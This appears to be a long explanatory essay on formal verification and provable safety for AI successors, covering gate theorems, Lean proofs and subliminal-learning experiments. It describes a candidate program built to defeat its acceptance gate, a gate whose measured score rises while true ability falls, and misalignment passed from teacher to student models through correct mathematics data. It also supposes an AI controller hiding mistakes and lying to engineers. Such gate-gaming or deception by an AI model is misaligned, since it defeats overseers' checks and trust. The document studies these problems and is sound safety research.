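*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, though it describes the world models as hard to build. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed.

The programme has since stopped investing in specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools and put its effort into the tools themselves, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had advanced faster than expected. In 2026 Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Nora Ammann its director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a sharper focus on tools and cybersecurity. In it, Ammann recalls that the original plan was to show the economic value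 of advanced AI in business and in safety-critical fields.

ARIA doesn't say that specifications were the problem. Still, people can often write good ones for cybersecurity. "Nobody can read this file without the key" is much easier to make precise than "this advice does no harm."

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by certain coding flaws in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This didn't guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that its computer wouldn't short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure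 rate only from 50% to 40%.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could build the necessary models. A leading 2022 simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life. Even with unlimited computing power, some threats would be hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether a specification against misinformation should forbid a genuine photograph that misleads people because someone posted it out of context.

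One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the real one, because proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make any of the pathogens on a list doesn't require simulating a human body. This seems right about the list, and Dalrymple and colleagues give that example, along with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. But a list won't include a pathogen that an AI system has only just designed.

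Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, answered in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems whose safety can be proved. General limits on deciding how programs behave rule out a method that works on every possible program, but engineers don't need one. When another commenter asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said his focus was on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. He wants untrusted AI systems to submit designs with proofs that trusted systems can check with little computation.

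A different commenter, who likes the idea of software that carries its own proofs, raised what seems to me the most serious objection to proving alignment. A programmer can specify what a program should do, but specifying that it "doesn't break anything else" would require knowing all the ways everything else can break. For example, the program might send an ordinary series of requests to someone else's database server and trigger a bug that nobody knows about.

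The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintains a popular software testing tool, says that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this sort of criticism by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That's a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't make the model accurate. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can audit.

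Proofs about successors already work when the specification is narrow. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system that can modify its own interpreter, the program that gives its code a meaning. A gate accepts a modification only if it comes with a proof that the new version is a conservative extension of the old one, which roughly means that code that already worked will give the same results. In one example, the modification lets a number act as a multiplier, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a modification that would double every numerical result.

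This specification is precise because it compares the new version with the old one, without defining what a good interpreter would do. As with goal preservation, an error in the old version will survive in every version that the gate accepts. The specification also doesn't constrain new behaviour, so a modification that made (2 3 4) evaluate to 9 would presumably be a conservative extension too.

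### A trained network has no line that contains its goal

The parent in the register example could open successor A's program and read "sum 8 and product 12." A neural network has no line like that, only a fixed series of arithmetic operations and the numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Training doesn't set aside a group of weights for the goal. If a network has something like a goal, the weights behind it may also help with grammar or chemistry, and nobody has a reliable way to separate the goal from these other functions.

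A correct specification wouldn't solve this by itself, because training a network on a goal doesn't guarantee that it adopts the goal, as later experiments illustrate. Proofs about networks are therefore usually about their behaviour, such as a proof that every input in a certain range leads to a certain kind of output.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of a set of 45 experimental neural networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and only five inputs, including the other aircraft's distance and speed. One property was that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft it was advising. Researchers have since proved properties of image classifiers with millions of weights, but typically only that small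 changes to one particular picture won't change its label.

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of small, single-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. The networks had the easy task of picking the largest of a few numbers, but the researchers got short proofs with good limits only by working out how the networks did it. Language models are many millions of times larger, and the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* considers even a model with a few billion weights far too large for verification tools.

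It may be possible to replace a network rather than verify it. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. Researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. The proof is about the code, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the code instead of the network.

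This won't work for everything a network can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how they recognise their own mother. Addition is also an unusually good case because everyone agrees on the right answers. If a method extracted code from the way a network comforts grieving people, nobody could prove the code correct, because nobody could state what it was supposed to compute.

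Dalrymple and colleagues mention a compromise in which people write the specification in logic but use trained networks for the concepts they can't define. For example, the specification could be "no patient is ever in danger," with a network classifying situations as dangerous or safe. A proof would then show that the network never detects danger in the world model, which is reassuring only if the network detects danger reliably. A capable planner might find situations that are terrible for patients but that the network classifies as safe, just as the controller's search found the overrated plan.

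### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

Mathematicians have much recent experience with the gap between a proof and its statement. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs and software for checking them. Mathlib is its main library of mathematics.

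In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement in the code is therefore false, but Lean still accepts it as meaningful.

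Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. Statements that are true but too weak cause more trouble, because their proofs succeed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily have assumed it did.

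Something similar happened with a problem of Paul Erdős's, number 124 in an online collection. It asks whether certain sums of powers can produce every sufficiently large whole number. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved in Lean that they can, if 1 counts as a power of each number (every number to the power of 0 is 1). Erdős's loose wording allowed this reading, but he and three colleagues had also conjectured a harder version without the 1s, which Aristotle's proof doesn't settle.

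Sometimes a successful proof is evidence that the statement is right. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the hardest ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it, because a mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

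A statement about goals doesn't have the same protection. If the engineers accidentally leave a hospital out of their specification for the grid, the specification becomes easier to prove, and nothing about the proof will seem strange.

Verified software has had bugs for related reasons. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. None were in the verified protocols. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the code for handling files and network messages, and others were in the specifications or the verification tools. The proofs ruled out the errors they covered, but the systems still depended on assumptions that turned out to be false.

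### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis certifies

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made public a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function's zeros are the complex numbers at which it equals 0. Some of them are −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

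Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code by the next day, and that several independent programs had checked the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

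Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. These formal proofs assume set theory, much as a parent agent that reasons in T₁ needs an assumption from outside T₀ to trust a successor that reasons in T₀.

The checkers established that the statement in the code follows from the axioms, but people had to establish that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. They had little to read, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* prints all of it, including some statements about related functions that the release also proves. The main statement is a definition in Mathlib. In words, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

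The statement has to exclude −2, −4 and −6 because they are zeros whose real parts aren't ½. It also excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one at 1. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll recall in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that the first version of the statement didn't exclude 1, and that two other mathematicians noticed. The omission did no harm because the arbitrary value happens to be about −0.977. If it had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with prime numbers.

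Experts in Lean and number theory had examined Mathlib's definition carefully before Alpöge's proof appeared. Two separate programs then confirmed that the theorem in his code was the same as Mathlib's, so nobody had to search 17 million lines for a subtle difference.

This work wasn't meant to establish anything about Claude's goals, and it didn't. The programs checked an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Mathematicians could therefore accept the theorem without trusting Claude, and a system with terrible goals could have produced the same files and passed the same checks. They didn't have to understand the argument either. Two days after the release, the draft explanation in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

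The proof shows that Claude is extraordinarily good at mathematics, and that people can safely use a result from a system they don't trust if they can state exactly what they want from it. The Riemann hypothesis suits this approach well because mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than 160 years and Mathlib already contained the zeta function. The engineers could probably also fit "no hospital loses power this winter" into twenty lines, but someone would first have to write definitions of "hospital" and "loses power" that correctly handled cases such as a patient on a ventilator at home.

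## Do incompleteness and undecidability limit proofs about goals too?

Even if the engineers finish those definitions and everyone agrees that the specification is right, they still have to show that a particular successor meets it. Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what the parent can prove about its successor's reasoning, and they may also limit what it can prove about its successor's goals.

Incompleteness and undecidability limit proofs about goals too. Suppose a controller runs the grid well and, in the background, searches through the proofs of Peano arithmetic one at a time. If it finds a proof of 0 = 1, it disconnects every hospital in the city, and it never disconnects one for any other reason. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the controller will never disconnect a hospital. But proving this in Peano arithmetic would also prove there that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's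 second theorem rules out. Peano arithmetic therefore can't prove that the controller never disconnects a hospital, even though the claim is precise and true.

A parent that reasoned in T₁, which adds the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic, could prove it. But that parent would have the same trouble with a controller that searched the proofs of T₁.

### Rice's theorem

The example is contrived, but the limit is general. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same is true of any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

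Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it has the property "never orders a hospital disconnected". Given any program M, we can build a controller that runs M without issuing any orders, then orders a hospital disconnected if M halts. This controller has the property exactly when M runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to decide, for every M, whether M halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

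*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to alignment. Some programs produce harmful outputs and others don't, so no program can identify the harmless ones in every case. Rice's theorem applies to soundness too, because whether a program ever outputs a false theorem is also a question about its outputs.

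The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how long it is. The parent could always find the line "sum 8 and product 12" in successor A's program. But a line like that might have no effect on what a program does, and no method can detect this in every case.

Rice's theorem also implies incompleteness. If a sound theory could prove or refute "this program never orders a hospital disconnected" for every program, a computer could decide the question by searching the theory's proofs until one settled it. No computer can decide this question for every program, so every sound theory whose axioms a computer can recognise leaves some of these statements unsettled.

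If the theory contains enough arithmetic, every program that it can prove neither safe nor unsafe is in fact safe. This is because if a program orders a hospital disconnected on some input, a record of that run proves the program unsafe. Incompleteness may therefore lead the engineers to reject some good successors, but it never forces them to accept a bad one.

### A candidate that defeats its gate

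*The Self-Improvement Problem* turns this into a theorem about gates, the procedures that accept or reject a proposed successor. In the theorem, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A proposed successor is good if it scores higher than the present program. The gate may read both programs, but it must always finish with a verdict.

Suppose the present program, p, outputs 0 and so scores 0. The candidate, q, contains a copy of the gate and runs it on p and q. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.)

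If a gate accepts q, then q is no better than p, and if it rejects q, then q is a real improvement. So no gate can be reliable and also accept every improvement. A better specification wouldn't fix this, because nothing is wrong with the score.

For a single gate, as the paper acknowledges, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. But Rice's theorem doesn't directly rule out an easier task than judging every candidate, which is to search a list and return one improvement if the list contains any. No search procedure can always do this either, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The list might begin with a program that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't, followed by endless copies of p. If the search picks the first program, that program isn't an improvement. If it doesn't, the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

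Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time, a computer could try every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, which would give a deterministic gate that never erred. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and a system that sees which of its proposals succeed can gradually learn to predict the gate.

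The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a program that always halts with an answer. They therefore don't rule out human oversight, but that is no reason to think a person reading a successor's code would judge it any better than a program would.

### What a time limit misses

*The Self-Improvement Problem* also describes a way to avoid this problem. If the gate considers only a fixed number of candidates, runs each for a fixed number of steps, and counts any that haven't finished as failures, it can try them all and pick one with a higher score whenever one exists. The trick with q no longer works because the gate spends up to the full time limit on each candidate, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself can't finish in time and scores 0.

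But the gate now measures something slightly different. Suppose the controller has to plan for six kinds of storm, and a correct plan is just as good if it takes a little longer than the test allows. The first version plans correctly for all six but is always too slow for the test. Each update speeds up planning for one kind of storm and ruins the plan for another.

| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
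|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update and is always correct about the measured score, but the controller loses half its ability to plan for storms. With 2k tasks, the same construction raises the measured score from 0 to k while lowering the true score from 2k to k. This can happen without any candidate deceiving the gate or containing a copy of it.

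Engineers could catch this by occasionally repeating the test with a much longer time limit. Nobody has worked out how quickly the true score could fall if the system proposing updates adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

### Building only machines that halt

Melo and colleagues think developers should build systems from parts and operations with proven properties, instead of training arbitrary systems and then trying to align them. They would also require every design to halt.

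An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs. Given a judge function that labels each output acceptable or unacceptable, a computer could in principle run the network on every input and check the results. Whether such a network is aligned is therefore decidable, but Melo and colleagues admit that the check may be impractical. An input of only 300 bits, far less than one page of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

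Melo and colleagues also suggest an easier method: run the judge on every output and replace any it rejects with a default output it accepts. The filtered grid controller would then never issue an order that the judge rejects. But developers often put a language model inside a loop, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. The loop may never end, and a judge that sees one output at a time could approve a hundred small orders that together overload a power line. To restore the guarantee of halting, Melo and colleagues would add a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps.

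They make clear that halting only makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, and doesn't make the system aligned. They also take the judge function as given. With a bad judge, the same filtering method would produce a provably misaligned system.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that halting machines don't solve the problem. A computer can check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, but a self-modifying system could take many forms, and Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee that covers every finite configuration. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) rules out a general method for this, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. Even one finite structure can be too large to search. Chess, for example, has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions.

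The engineers, though, only need to know about the next successor on the hardware they own, so they don't need a method that covers every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't prevent them from finding out, although the size of the search makes it difficult.

### Will a safe system stay safe?

Gumbau Mezquita also considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Suppose the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions. Then no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

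Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system *already known to be safe* will still be safe after its next modification. That doesn't follow. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification rule always produces a program that gives an output for at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" would be right about all of them.

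The conclusion does hold for some other rules. If an update switches on previously idle code, predicting the update's effect requires predicting what arbitrary code will do.

Designers can also choose a rule that never makes a safe program unsafe, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Amin's gate for changes to an interpreter works roughly like this, and it can accept one proven modification after another. So Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in claiming that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. Gumbau Mezquita also says that self-modifying systems need not be unsafe.

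Gumbau Mezquita argues that if one AI system supervised another, a weaker supervisor would see only part of the other system's behaviour, while one strong enough to represent all of it would be just as hard to certify and would need its own supervisor. The point about weaker supervisors is a good argument against relying on tests. A test that checks only a finite set of inputs and accepts any system that handles them correctly would accept a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others.

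But a gate can check a proof instead of judging by observation. Programs far simpler than Claude did this in November 2026, when they checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### A system that never makes a false claim

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". This is nearly what soundness means for a successor, although the word "safe" might suggest that the theorem is about goals. A later version of the paper calls this property accuracy. A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe in this sense, and it is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

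In the simplest version of the proof, a program queries the system about whether the program itself always halts. If the answer is yes, the program loops forever. Otherwise it halts immediately. A system that never makes a false claim can't answer yes, so the program halts. Anyone who trusts the system can use this argument to prove that the program halts, but the system can never output that answer.

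People do better than the system here because they assume something about it that it can't prove about itself. A parent that reasons in T₁ has the same advantage over a successor that reasons in T₀.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties, including whether a program ever enters a state listed as harmful. Suppose engineers rely on a trusted system to approve successors, and it never makes a false claim. Under mild conditions, there will be a successor that the engineers can prove harmless but the system can't approve.

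A similar argument applies when there is a time limit. For any limit, some program won't finish in time, and people who trust the system can prove this in a few lines. The system itself must either run for almost the whole time limit or answer "don't know". The always-halting machines that Melo and colleagues want can avoid undecidability, but self-reference can still make them slow.

Panigrahy and Sharan stress that these are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also write that safety has "many facets" beyond their definitions. Successor B, for example, could meet their definition of safety perfectly and still cost its owner $1,000. They add that even stating safety objectives formally can be hard.

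### Choosing a successor that can be checked

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that undecidability makes perfect alignment "mathematically unattainable", and they propose letting varied, partly misaligned systems keep one another in check. But undecidability means only that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it is aligned. That doesn't rule out aligned programs, or even a proof that a particular program is aligned. For example, we can prove that a controller whose only possible order is "change nothing" will never order a hospital disconnected.

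The engineers choose what to build, so they can choose designs that are easy to check. They can also accept a successor only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. If the proof system is sound, every successor accepted this way meets the specification. This rule would reject the controller that searches for a proof of 0 = 1, which engineers have no need to build, unless someone supplied a proof from a stronger theory.

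*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that a gate of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorem leaves open whether these are all absurd programs that nobody would want or include the designs that matter most. One reason for concern is the Löbian obstacle, which affects successors that act on proofs in the parent's own theory, and such successors aren't absurd. Another is that the most capable systems today are trained networks, which nobody designed to be easy to check.

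*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) recommends attaching a proof to each decision instead of trying to build a verifier that covers them all. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan shows that, once n is large enough, a sound theory can't prove of any particular decision that it both complies with a policy and has complexity greater than n. If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and print the decision, so the decision would have low complexity after all.

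The theorem is about proving that a decision is both complex and compliant, but the engineers only care whether it complies. The theorem therefore doesn't support Hasan's inference that no verifier can certify every compliant decision above a given complexity. If the policy is that an order must not contain a hospital's circuit number, a computer can check any order by reading it, however complex the rest is.

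### How many improvements would a reliable gate reject?

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares a gate that demands proof with a classifier that learns to recognise safe changes. The classifier might score each proposed change and accept those above a threshold. Suppose the scores of good and bad changes form two overlapping bell curves, one standard deviation apart. Over a million steps, the classifier's chances of accepting a bad change may add up to no more than 1.

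To stay within that limit, the threshold has to be so high that even the best possible classifier would accept only about 87 out of a million good changes. A gate that could prove half of the good changes safe would accept 500,000 and no bad ones. Over 100 steps with the same total risk, the classifier would accept about 9% of good changes and the gate 50%, so a classifier may be adequate for a short series of updates.

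The figure of one half is an assumption, and the hard part is finding proofs that take so little computation. Scrivens starts with a robot controller that has been fully checked on a fixed set of journeys. Let m be the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle on any of them. Let L be a number such that moving the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Then the robot can't hit an obstacle on those journeys after any change smaller than m/L, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change.

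In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested this on a controller with 240 parameters. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, the gate could accept changes smaller than about 0.0073. It accepted all 500 changes in the test, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation. None of the eighteen classifiers used to screen changes to the same controller combined limited risk with continued improvement.

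The comparison was uneven, however, because the classifiers were tested on random changes about 30 times larger, only 19% of which were safe. A typical change would have moved the parameters by about 0.15, about 20 times further than the proof-based gate allows, so the gate would have rejected practically all of them. In this test, Scrivens also estimated L from samples, with a safety factor of 2.5, though a separate calculation gave provable values for networks with up to 17,408 parameters.

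The experiment does show that a gate can certify small steps from a safe starting point with very little computation. A system can go further by thoroughly checking its new position and starting again from there. In one robot-arm simulation, ten such rounds produced a real improvement with no detected violations.

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate accepted an estimated 35.2% of good changes. Scrivens counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its earlier value. All 50 of the accepted changes that Scrivens sampled met this test, but a model that gave terrible advice in fluent English could also meet it.

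A test on a much larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B, used prompts to check for unsafe behaviour. When Scrivens replaced the original check with a stricter one, the new check caught 20 violations that the first had missed, and the gate still accepted 75.5% of the changes. Scrivens says the experiment validates the mechanism and "not the adequacy of the safety oracle", the check that defines what counts as safe.

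### Three separate obstacles

All these results assume that somebody has already supplied an objective. It is a score in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a judge function for Melo and colleagues, and a policy for Hasan. Gumbau Mezquita starts with a set of acceptable behaviours, and Panigrahy and Sharan start with a property such as halting or avoiding listed states. None of the theorems shows that people can't say what they want from a successor, or helps them say it.

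| Obstacle | Theorem behind it | Which half it limits | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a successor that reasons in the parent's own theory | Löb's theorem | Reasoning directly. Goals are affected when the parent needs the successor's soundness to prove that its actions will achieve G. | A stronger theory, direct calculation, or probabilities in place of proofs |
| Deciding how an arbitrary program will behave | Rice's theorem | Both | Designs that are easy to check, and a reliable gate that may reject good candidates |
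| Saying what people want | None of these | Goals | Precise specifications for narrow tasks, but no known method for everything people care about |

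## What do experiments show about capable reasoning and unwanted goals?

A language model has neither axioms nor a goal written as a formula, so experimenters measure how often its answers are correct, and sometimes whether each step of its working is valid, as a substitute for soundness. As a substitute for a goal, they look at how the model behaves across many situations, especially ones its training didn't cover.

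Experiments test weaker properties than soundness and alignment. A model can reach the right answer through a mistaken step, and a score of 95% on a mathematics test falls far short of never proving a falsehood. Behaviour is only indirect evidence of a goal. If an AI grid controller edits one outage report, it may have misread an instruction. If it also hides mistakes in the accounts and lies when engineers question it, a shared cause becomes more likely.

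Still, the substitutes let researchers test whether a model can reason well without having good goals in practice, as the orthogonality thesis implies is possible. Researchers can train a model only on correct reasoning and check whether it still behaves badly, or make a model behave badly and check whether its reasoning gets worse.

### Correct mathematics from a misaligned teacher

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the first test. They gave one model, the teacher, an unusual trait and had it produce seemingly unrelated text. They removed anything that hinted at the trait and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. In the simplest version, a teacher with a preference for owls continued sequences of three-digit numbers. After training on these numbers, the student named the owl as its favourite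 animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher model solve school mathematics problems, showing its working, and kept only the solutions with correct answers. Student models trained on these solutions sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to mathematics.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to give bad advice or bad criticism about medicine or sport. Each copy then served as the teacher for a student, a fresh copy of the original model. The student trained on a standard set of mathematics problems, and an AI judge then scored its answers to questions about medicine and sport. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent, so gibberish didn't raise the misalignment rate.

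| What the model had trained on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (the original model) | 6.7% |
| Bad advice or criticism (the teachers) | 83.3% |
| The teacher's solutions to the mathematics problems | 25.6% |
| Its own solutions, with the teacher rating each word | 24.5% |
| The teacher's solutions, plus its probabilities for every possible next word | 28% to 32% |
| The correct answers supplied with the problems, plus the teacher's probabilities | 21.8% |

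The student in the last row was trained on correct answers to mathematics problems. The teacher did not write these answers and supplied only its probabilities for each next word. This training still tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

Training on mathematics passed on much less of the teacher's misalignment than training on ordinary prompts did. With a smaller set of harmless everyday requests, the students' rates reached 58% to 72%. In another experiment, Askin and colleagues varied which model wrote the training text and which supplied the probabilities. The students' rates depended far more on which model was the teacher than on which had written the text. A teacher that had learned to be bad at medical tutoring produced students with an average rate of 52.8% on its own text and 51.7% on text from a model that had learned to write bad sports summaries. When the second model was the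 teacher, the averages were 12.8% and 16.4%.

If the grid engineers let the old controller train its replacement on worked solutions, the replacement could pick up the old controller's habits even if the engineers check every solution and all of them are correct.

Training on correct data doesn't guarantee that a student reasons soundly, and these figures don't measure whether the students got better at mathematics. The test questions also came from the same few areas in which the teachers had learned to misbehave. A model that gives bad advice about sports injuries has learned a tendency, but it may not have a goal as definite as successor B's goal of a product of 15.

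The same channel can also reduce misalignment. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, the students returned almost to the original model's level of alignment, regardless of what had made them misaligned.

### Why a trait can travel through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain what they had found. It applies when the teacher and student start with identical weights.

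Suppose a teacher and a student start as identical copies of a tiny model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, both set to 0. The model's answer to a number puzzle is w₁ + w₂, and its fondness for owls is w₁. Training the teacher to love owls raises its w₁ to 1, which also changes its answer to the puzzle from 0 to 1. The student then learns to copy that answer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights affect the answer equally, so both rise to 0.5. The student now gives the teacher's answer exactly, and its fondness for owls has risen from 0 to 0.5, although it was trained only on the puzzle answer.

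The general argument is much the same. Let d be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the unrelated task respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

s = η JᵀJd

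where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = η ‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if Jd is zero, in which case the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student copies. Otherwise the student's first step moves it partly in the teacher's direction.

Identical starting weights matter because two networks can use their weights differently. If the student's fondness for owls were w₁ − w₂, the same training would raise both weights to 0.5 and leave the fondness at 0. Cloud and colleagues' attempts at transfer between models with independent starting weights failed, which is consistent with this explanation.

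*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the student's first training step, whereas real training takes many, and later steps could move the student in a different direction. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examined training over many steps in small networks that recognise handwritten digits and found that the overlap persisted and contributed to the transfer. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), some very regular inputs can prevent transfer, because learning from them hardly affects the parts of the network that the trait depends on.

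### When the transfer fails

Follow-up studies in 2026 disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on to a network instead of all its weights. In their tests on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a liking for eagles transferred well with a medium-sized add-on and poorly with a very small or very large one. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. A liking for dolphins never transferred.

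Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on a short standing instruction about the model's identity. In one test, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time when the instruction matched the one in its training, but only 12.9% of the time when the instruction was left out. An engineer who tested the student without its usual instruction might conclude that nothing had been passed on.

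Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, while training all its weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, so the condition in Cloud and colleagues' theorem isn't necessary for transfer.

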